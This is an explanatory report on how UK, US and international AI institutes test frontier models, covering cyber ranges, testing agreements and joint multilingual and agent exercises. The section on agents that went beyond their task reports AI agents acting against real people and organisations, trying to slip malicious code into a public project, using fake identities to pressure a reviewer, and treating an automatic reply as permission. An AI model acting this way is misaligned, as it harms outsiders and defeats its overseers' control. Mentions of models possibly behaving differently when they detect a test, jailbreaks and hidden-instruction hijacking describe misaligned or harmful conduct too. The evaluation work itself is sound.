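Capture-the-flag puzzles test one hacking skill at a time, but a real attack may require dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish.

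The model starts with access to the network and explicit instructions to attack it. It then works alone and can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. The institute usually runs each recent model ten times and records how many steps the model completes.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range "The Last Ones". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested in May, finished in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, after the earlier version had failed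 it. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, but the institute later gave the figure as 3 of 10.

Ten attempts can show that a model is able to do something, but they are too few to estimate precisely how often it will succeed. With 3 successes in 10, a standard 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The improvement from 3 to 6 successes is also uncertain. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

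Success rates on long chains also change abruptly. If the 32 steps were equally hard and the model had one try at each, it would need to succeed at each step about 96% of the time to finish the chain 30% of the time, and about 98% of the time to finish it 60% of the time. In the real range, models can retry and some steps are harder than others, but the calculation helps explain how a fairly small improvement can take a model from never finishing to finishing often.

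The range is easier to attack because nobody defends the network, it has little defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms that would alert a security team. The model also starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. For these reasons, the institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

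The test may underestimate the models in one respect. Mythos Preview was still getting further as its budget approached 100 million tokens, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

### A harder range

Later in 2026 the institute ran models on a range with better defences, called Zero Energy. The institute had spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released that year would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that two models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

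Unlike "The Last Ones", Zero Energy has no planted attack route, and its security controls are stronger. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design of those controls. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A criminal gang could easily afford that if it could get the model without its safeguards.

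This is much stronger evidence than the April result, but it also has gaps. The institute tested the models with their safeguards switched off. It also turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and the network had no security team to respond to the attack. An error in the range's router gave the models access to internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The test therefore shows what the models can do once they are inside a network, but not whether they can get in. The institute plans to run separate tests that start inside and outside the network.

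Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quoted Peter Haigh of the NCSC as saying that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, so a company that lacks the defences missing from the simulation may not find their absence reassuring.

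### How fast hacking ability is growing

To measure the trend, the institute uses shorter tasks and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It works out the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this "time horizon" was 16 minutes. The institute then fits a curve to the best models' results and calculates how long the horizon takes to double.

In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which means growing about 2.8 times in a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024, or about 5.9 times in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, though UK AISI said it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a one-off jump.

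There is some support for the faster estimate. It stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out, and results from METR, which measures time horizons on software tasks, imply 4.2 months. The weak point is that only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the institute has few human timings for them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the test can no longer measure the model's limit.

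The institute also limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, one-fortieth of the maximum on the cyber ranges. It does this to keep results comparable over time, and because without the limit the latest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The estimates are therefore more useful for following the trend than for judging what a determined attacker could do today.

### Agents that went beyond their task

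On 28 July 2026, the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a hacking test. Some of the AI agents in the test had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused the code. The institute stopped the test within about an hour and found no evidence of real-world harm.

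AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs.

However, one in five isn't a reliable rate for Mythos 5, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used what an earlier one had left behind. The institute also contributed by giving the agents internet access, having the developers' misuse filters switched off, and not telling the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents also went out of bounds in runs with the right instructions. The institute can't yet say when the agents understood that their targets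 were real.

The behaviour began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the runs live, and general security monitoring caught the behaviour three days later. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

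In September the institute reported similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, this time entirely inside a simulation. Astra completed an attack on software outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. When the institute made the limits explicit in the instructions, Astra still occasionally went beyond them. It often asked for permission first, and sometimes treated an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement as approval.

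Studying this in a simulation is much safer, but the model may have detected the simulation and behaved differently, which the institute called the main limitation of the result. The institute still thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. It also said that tests based on past incidents can't be relied on to find new kinds of failure.

### What different levels of access allow

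With black-box access, a tester can send a model requests and read its replies, much like an ordinary customer. This is enough to prove that a safeguard can fail, since that takes only one successful jailbreak. It is less useful for showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because a model that doesn't show the ability may simply be refusing.

Grey-box access gives the tester something more, such as a version of the model without safeguards, its full chain of thought, or details of how its filters work. The tester can then measure the model's abilities separately from its safeguards. If a model without safeguards still fails after serious elicitation, the developer has a much better argument that the model lacks the ability.

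With white-box access, the tester can examine a model's weights and its internal calculations as it runs. This could reveal signs that the model is hiding an ability or has recognised a test, which is the doubt about the GPT-6 Astra result. The tester can also retrain the model to see what someone who stole it could make it do. But researchers can't yet interpret the calculations reliably, so white-box access can't prove that a model is safe.

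UK AISI has had grey-box access to leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. As a "trusted testing partner", AISI's phrase in the incident report, it can have the developers' misuse filters disabled. It has also tested versions that the public can't use. Neither that report nor its account of the Mythos Preview tests describes access to the weights. AISI doesn't need a developer's permission to test models whose weights anyone can download.

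### What it cannot do

UK AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that it depends on developers' goodwill. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that ministers confirmed in October 2026 that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It also reports that Anthropic had told the institute that nobody outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1.

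Even with full access, the institute wouldn't certify a model as safe. It ruled that out when it was founded, and its findings since suggest that it couldn't honestly do so. On 29 November 2026, it wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported. Burnham responded by offering AI companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, though the companies can decline it.

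Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explained that the institute also cannot ban a model. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. OpenAI alone decided to release the model, and did so with safeguards designed to block the attacks that the institute had seen.

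## How does the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models?

CAISI tests American companies' models under voluntary agreements, much as UK AISI does, but it has less money and publishes very little about those models. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put UK AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's, because it added half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund to CAISI's total. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff, but CAISI has a reputation for some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI.

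### The testing agreements

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute. The companies promised the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reported that the agreements also covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks.

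Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, renamed the centre in June 2025. He told it to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that could threaten national security, and look for backdoors in foreign systems, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. CAISI then renegotiated its two existing agreements to match the administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 brought the number of companies to five. Amazon and Meta, the Forum's other two members, were not among the five.

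NIST says the agreements allow CAISI to test models before release and to assess them again afterwards. Developers "frequently", but apparently not always, supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

The agreements also support testing in classified settings. A realistic test of weapons knowledge may contain classified questions, which officials can't send to a company's ordinary servers. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government specialists in AI and national security that CAISI convenes.

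NIST announced the agreements without publishing their text. In the announcement, it didn't specify how long before release a company must hand over a model, which models the agreements cover, what CAISI may publish, or what happens if CAISI finds something dangerous just before a launch. How useful the access is depends heavily on these terms. If CAISI received a model three days before release, for instance, it could run automated benchmarks but not an uplift study. According to Transformer, the Department of Commerce removed a section about the three new agreements from its website later in May without explanation.

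### Written guidance

NIST has issued two draft guides that bear on this kind of testing. Following either is voluntary.

The first, NIST AI 800-1, is about managing the risk that people will deliberately misuse a powerful model. It asks a developer to:

- work out how people might misuse a planned model
- decide in advance how it will manage the risk, including what level of risk is unacceptable
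- protect the model's weights from theft
- measure the risk, and release the model only once it has the risk under control
- watch for misuse after release and respond to it
- publish information about how it did all this

These steps are close to the Forum's advice and have the same gap, since the developer decides how much risk is too much. NIST published a second public draft in January 2025, days before the change of administration, which added material on chemical, biological and cyber risks. It also put more weight on "marginal risk", the danger a model adds to what people could do without it. Measuring marginal risk is sensible when a model is compared with a textbook. But if every developer compares its new model with its competitors' existing ones, each can call the danger it adds small while the total keeps growing.

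The second guide, NIST AI 800-2, came out as an initial public draft in January 2026. It covers automated benchmarks for language models, which take few enough resources to run on every release. The guide advises testers to decide what they want to measure before choosing a benchmark that measures it, then record settings such as the prompts, tools and budget, and check the test for errors. It also advises them to report the statistical uncertainty and claim no more than the test supports. For example, a tester might report that a model solved 18 of 40 hacking puzzles, but wouldn't conclude from that alone that it could break into a bank's network.

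If the Forum's members followed this guide, outsiders could at least see why two companies got different scores on the same benchmark. They still couldn't compare companies that used different benchmarks, which is the more common problem in cyber testing.

Agents are harder to test this way. Sayash Kapoor, who researches agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. In his example, an agent books the right flight but makes a huge mistake along the way. A test that checks only the booking would miss that mistake.

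### The joint tests of 2024

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. Their published report on each model covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and compared the model with several others. Each institute ran its own tests, so the two could compare findings.

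To test hacking ability, the American institute used 40 publicly available puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13 (32.5%), and the best comparison model solved 14. The following month, o1 solved 18 (45%), and the best comparison model again solved 14.

The first result shows no meaningful difference. The second is only weak evidence of progress, because the margin was four puzzles. Even if o1 solved every puzzle the other model solved and four more, two equally good models would produce a split that lopsided about one time in eight. The puzzles were also public, so solutions might have been in a model's training data.

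The institute also asked the models to improve other machine-learning models. On a scale where 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the best human result, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 57%, compared with 48% for the best comparison model. The institutes also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet's built-in safeguards and found that publicly known jailbreaks got past them in most cases.

Both models are obsolete, and the tests were simple compared with UK AISI's later cyber ranges. But they produced a public US government report with scores for a named American model, and there have been few such reports since.

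### Tests of Chinese models

CAISI's later public reports have mostly been about Chinese models with downloadable weights, which it can test without an agreement. The first, published on 30 September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. It covered performance, cost, security and censorship.

According to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads while doing a task for someone else. DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the American models to follow such instructions. A business can't tell from this ratio how often an attack would succeed, because it could mean 12%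 against 1% or 60% against 5%.

The jailbreak results are easier to interpret. *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models* reported that DeepSeek complied with 94% of malicious prompts and the American models with 8%. This difference matters to a company that wants to build a customer service bot on DeepSeek, but less to a determined attacker, who can download the model and train away any refusals.

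The report had a clear political purpose. In his AI Action Plan, President Trump had told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. Officials described the subject as "adversary AI", as South China Morning Post's *Tech war* (2025) noted. In a NIST statement, Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Congressman Darin LaHood promptly cited the report to support a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices.

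None of this makes the measurements wrong. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat the tests, which outsiders can't do with most of CAISI's work. Senator Ted Budd said in a June 2026 letter that such reports help researchers and businesses avoid unsafe platforms (Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026)). CAISI's later findings were less flattering to the United States. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the centre found that this model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still trailed the leading American ones but showed growing depth in China's AI sector.

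The criticism is stronger when applied to what CAISI chooses to publish. CAISI describes the Chinese models' weaknesses in detail and uses the American models mainly for comparison. Lutnick's conclusion also went well beyond what the tests showed. A high jailbreak rate is a good reason to add safeguards to a model, but it doesn't show that using foreign AI is dangerous in general.

### Kimi K3

In July 2026 CAISI and UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3. They ran it on "The Last Ones", UK AISI's simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, TechInformed reported. GLM-5.2, which the agencies considered the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June, reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

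The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so comparing 17 steps with 28.5 understates how far Kimi K3 was behind the leaders. Still, anyone could download Kimi K3, and its average on this one test was about the same as that of Claude Opus 4.6, the second-best model when UK AISI published its results three months earlier, in April.

The gap was wider on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build a working attack from a known software flaw. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to ThreatCluster's *Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*. An attacker usually wants to run code of their own choosing on the target. Kimi K3 did not achieve this in any of the 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20. Kimi K3's score evidently reflects credit for partial progress.

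NIST reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The agencies concluded that the model could break into small, weakly defended systems on its own if it was given network access and told to attack. UK AISI had reached much the same conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic could restrict who used Mythos Preview, but nobody can recall Kimi K3's weights.

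### How much CAISI publishes

CAISI said in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. At least five were public by then: the two joint reports from 2024, the DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking reports from 2025, and a report on DeepSeek V4 Pro dated 1 May 2026, which Budd (2026) cites. CAISI published its Kimi K3 assessment in July.

The published share may be even smaller than five in 40. NIST cited "more than 40 such evaluations" right after describing tests under its agreements with developers. If the total covers only those tests, it excludes all the reports on Chinese models, leaving two public reports, both from 2024.

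Some secrecy is necessary, especially about unreleased models and weapons. But the 2024 reports show that CAISI can publish scores for a named American model without revealing anything dangerous, and UK AISI still publishes such scores regularly.

In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order, which Trump signed on 2 June, invites companies to give the government access to frontier models up to 30 days before wider release. It also puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA director decides when to share those assessments with developers and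 researchers. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

The pause can't have been total, since the Kimi K3 assessment came out the following month. Perhaps officials made an exception for a Chinese model, or for joint work with Britain. But they may have narrowed the reports on Chinese models too. In an August letter to Lutnick, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) cited reporting that CAISI's latest reports on these models no longer included results on propaganda and censorship, although the AI Action Plan had asked for that research.

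### Influence on decisions

CAISI has continued to test models, but it is hard to find a decision that its tests changed. In 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but played only a peripheral part in these decisions, with senior officials and business leaders who had access to the president having more say. Transformer also noted that in their system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable, the companies credited UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none.

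System cards are an imperfect record, because a tester may report a flaw privately and the company chooses what to mention. CAISI has found serious flaws. OpenAI said in September 2025 that CAISI had discovered two new ones in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together they could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The company had good reason to fix such flaws, but it is less clear what it would do if CAISI's findings gave it reason to delay a profitable model.

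### New leadership and the Super Intelligence Force

CAISI had two directors in 2026, and both had left by late July. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, served for four days in April. According to a Washington Post report summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Chris Fall took over about a week later and resigned in July. In his letter, Khanna treated both departures as removals by the White House, but Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reported that a Commerce official said Fall's appointment had been temporary from the start. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

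The centre's name has also changed. On 29 September Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. By November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). For now, the order defines super intelligence as the same technologies that federal law already calls AI, so the new name doesn't by itself change which technologies the centre works on.

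The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, may matter more. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it alongside officials including the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. According to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026), it is due to report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and what the federal government should do about them. Its subjects include cybersecurity, biosecurity, standards and incident reporting, all of which overlap with CAISI's work.

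In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or tone down findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could happen, but if CAISI doesn't publish its results, outsiders won't be able to tell whether anyone has changed them.

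The article described a change in whom the staff answer to but gave no sign of a change in how they test models. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the House science committee unanimously approved a bill in June to establish CAISI in law with $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million.

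## How do other countries' institutes test, and do their results agree?

The British and American institutes belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of ten government bodies. The other members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. In their *Mission statement*, issued in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, the members promised to help governments and the public understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest ways of reducing them.

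The network later dropped "safety" from its name, as its two best-known members had done. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reported that it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in December 2025. The UK government, which became the network's coordinator at the same time, said the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

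Between November 2024 and July 2025, the members published three joint testing exercises. Their main aim was to find out how much the results depend on the tester, not to judge the models.

### One model, three scores

In the autumn of 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used public benchmarks, including GSM8K, which contains school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. Both were too easy to show differences between the best models, but that didn't matter here.

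Singapore initially measured the model's score on GSM8K at 89.9%, the UK at 94.8% and the US at 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason before answering. Singapore and the US had even used the same eight examples.

The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to output parsing and token limits. Output parsing is how the software finds the answer in the model's reply. Suppose the right answer is 18, and the model ends with "so she earns $18 a day". A parser that takes the last number in the reply will mark this correct, but one that requires the reply to end in a number will mark it wrong. A model can also solve the problem but get no credit because a token limit cuts it off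 before it gives its answer.

After the institutes aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2% with no change in the model. The Singapore and US scores were now almost identical, while the UK's was still 1.6 points below the US score, possibly because the UK used different worked examples.

On SQuAD2.0 the institutes deliberately prompted the model in different ways:

| Institute | Worked examples | Reasoning before answering | Instructions | Score |
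|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The American testers had also spent extra time improving their prompts. All of these scores are correct, but the British score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score to what the model can do when someone makes an effort. The higher score matters more when the ability being tested is dangerous.

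The same model could score 73.3 in a UK test and 82.7 in a US one. If the two institutes had published those scores for different models, most readers would have concluded that the second was better. A nine-point gap between two institutes' results therefore means little unless both publish their prompts, settings and scoring rules. Explaining a disagreement about school maths, where every question has a definite answer, took shared code and logs. Disagreements over weapons tests will be harder to explain, because institutes can't share those tests as freely.

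### Ten languages

The next exercise, in February 2025, tested whether safeguards work in languages other than English. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Every network member except the US is listed as a participant in both this exercise and the third.

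*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.

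On average, human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results were usually a little worse in other languages than in English, with the widest gaps on jailbreaks. In Japan's run, attacks that hide instructions in a prompt succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. But the models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

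The institutes also used a third model to grade the replies, then had people check its grades. The human and model grades differed more than 5% of the time in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin.

These errors can change the result considerably. In one set of 400 Japanese replies, people judged 81 unacceptable, but the grading model caught only 41 of them. As a result, it rated about 90% of the replies acceptable, while people rated about 80% acceptable. It didn't reject any reply that people accepted. In Kiswahili, it also made the opposite mistake and rejected some safe replies.

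The grader often missed replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful details. In a French test, a model told to keep the password "Delta012" secret declined to reveal it, but added that the password was not "Delta012". The grader counted this as a successful defence.

The human labels weren't perfect either. The Japanese team noted that annotators could see which model had written a reply and how the grader had marked it, which may have influenced them. French and English annotators judged similar answers about disabling copyright enforcement differently because they disagreed on how much detail made an answer usable.

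A translated prompt can also stop testing what it was meant to test. One prompt was about infringing the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Canada's institute, which reviewed the Cantonese replies, pointed out that the poem is out of copyright in Canada. Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture rather than translating them literally. This makes each test more realistic, but results become harder to compare across languages as the prompts differ more.

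### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

The network's third exercise, published in July 2025, covered agents. In the half that Singapore led, two unnamed models used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks tested whether the agents would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Model A was large and had closed weights, and Model B was smaller and downloadable.

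The criteria for passing depended on the task. If the user asked for something harmful, the agent had to refuse. If the request was harmless but a file contained a hidden malicious instruction, the agent had to ignore the instruction and do the job. If a harmless request was risky or unclear, the agent had to find a safe way to complete the task or ask for clarification. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that Model A passed 46% of the time on average and Model B 23%.

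These figures reflect the agents' competence as well as their safety. An agent could fail because it couldn't complete a harmless task, which happened about 30% of the time in English. Incompetence could also make an agent look safer. On the tasks about leaking information, Model B's pass rate was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute examined the runs and concluded that the models were worse at operating the tools in Farsi, so they often left harmful tasks half-finished. The institute expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

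Even the institutes' accounts of the same runs differ slightly. Canada's analysis puts Model A's overall pass rate in English at 57.1%, and France's at 60%. The report doesn't explain the difference, but the institutes may have differed in how they treated runs that nobody could classify.

Automated grading was less reliable than it had been for chatbots. Depending on the language, one grading model disagreed with human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. In some cases an agent started a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. Annotators failed it for starting, while a grading model passed it because it hadn't finished. Agents' behaviour is probably harder to grade than a chatbot's reply, but disagreement may also have risen because the organisers this time kept the grading models' verdicts off the annotators' main sheets, leaving annotators less inclined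 to agree with them.

Korea and Singapore later ran a separate test of agents doing routine office tasks. Werner (2026) reported in *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* that the agents risked leaking data even when nobody was attacking them.

### Agents that hack

UK AISI led the other half of the July exercise, on hacking, and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes the AI Office's part. The three partners used two downloadable models, called E and F, and two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, Cybench (40 professional-level tasks) and Intercode (79 easier ones). Korea AISI also lists Cybench among the benchmarks in the February exercise.

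The testers changed one setting at a time and found that the choice of benchmark mattered most. With comparable settings, Model E solved 67.5% of Intercode and 10.5% of Cybench, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. If one institute reported only Intercode and another only Cybench, their readers would get very different impressions of how well the same model can hack.

Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 lowered Model E's average score on Intercode by 39.1% but hardly changed Model F's. (Seah and colleagues' closing summary swaps the two models' names.) Testing every model at the same temperature therefore isn't necessarily fair, because that temperature may suit one model better than another.

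Doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely improved the results, as both models had mostly stopped improving before 1 million. But a limit high enough for these models could hide the abilities of later ones such as Claude Mythos Preview, which made use of far larger budgets on UK AISI's cyber range. Seah and colleagues sensibly suggest trying a comparable model at several limits before the main test.

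Some failures were the testers' fault. The instructions for one Intercode task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. The testers found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. They thought most of these tasks could still be solved another way, but the scores may be too low, and the comparison between the models may be unfair.

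### What the members have agreed

In February 2026 the members announced eight points of consensus in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed, among other things, that testers should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report uncertainty, and check for problems, for instance by reading transcripts. The joint exercises had shown that skipping these basic steps causes problems.

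The members left five questions open, including how to test a complete AI product and whether evaluations should start from a model of the risk, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends.

The network completed its first detailed guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guide distinguishes between producing answers and scoring them. It recommends always scoring different models' answers in the same way. Whether testers should also use the same prompts depends on the purpose of the test, because a prompt that doesn't suit a model reveals little about what it can do. By this rule, the three SQuAD2.0 scores are legitimate answers to different questions, but Singapore's first GSM8K score was a mistake.

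The guide also calls for testers to check automated graders against human judgements and to record every change they make to a prompt. It suggests keeping a benchmark's questions or answers private so that models can't learn them in training. The American centre recently did this with DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it developed with the company Scale AI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. However, keeping this material private makes the results harder for outsiders to reproduce.

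The guide is for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. It doesn't cover red-teaming or uplift studies, and it refers readers elsewhere for the problems of testing agents. The members have therefore agreed on how to run the cheapest tests, but not yet the most informative ones. They plan to work on agent testing next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

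### Different priorities

Three institutes published their own papers alongside the guide. Singapore's is about testing a whole AI system in realistic conditions. A bank that builds a customer service agent, for example, would test the agent with its tools and data, not just the model inside it. Singapore also has a starter kit for testing such applications. Such testing is useful to the bank, but it doesn't show what an attacker could do with the same model without restrictions.

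France's institute focuses more on deciding what to test when money and time are short. It advises evaluators to ask first what decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, and to start with quick tests that show whether a longer one is worthwhile. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withholding dangerous material such as weapons questions and working jailbreaks.

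China is not a member of the network. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines", which serve as early warnings, and "red lines", which no model should cross. These are similar to the capability thresholds in Western companies' safety frameworks, although the two sides don't test together.

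The joint exercises didn't depend on the early access that some developers give the British and American institutes. Anyone could download the models in the main tests, apart from Model A, and nothing in the report suggests that Model A was unreleased. An institute that can test only public models can still warn users and check developers' claims, but it can't find a danger before the public has the model.

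## What does a company promise when it joins or signs?

The British and American institutes can test unreleased models only because companies agree to it, and many companies published safety frameworks only after promising to. Most of these promises are in a few short documents. Signatories mainly promise to have procedures, such as a safety review or an outside audit, rather than to reach a particular level of safety. The exception is the Seoul commitments of May 2024, which include a promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. None of the collective pledges has a published penalty for breaking it.

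### Joining the Forum

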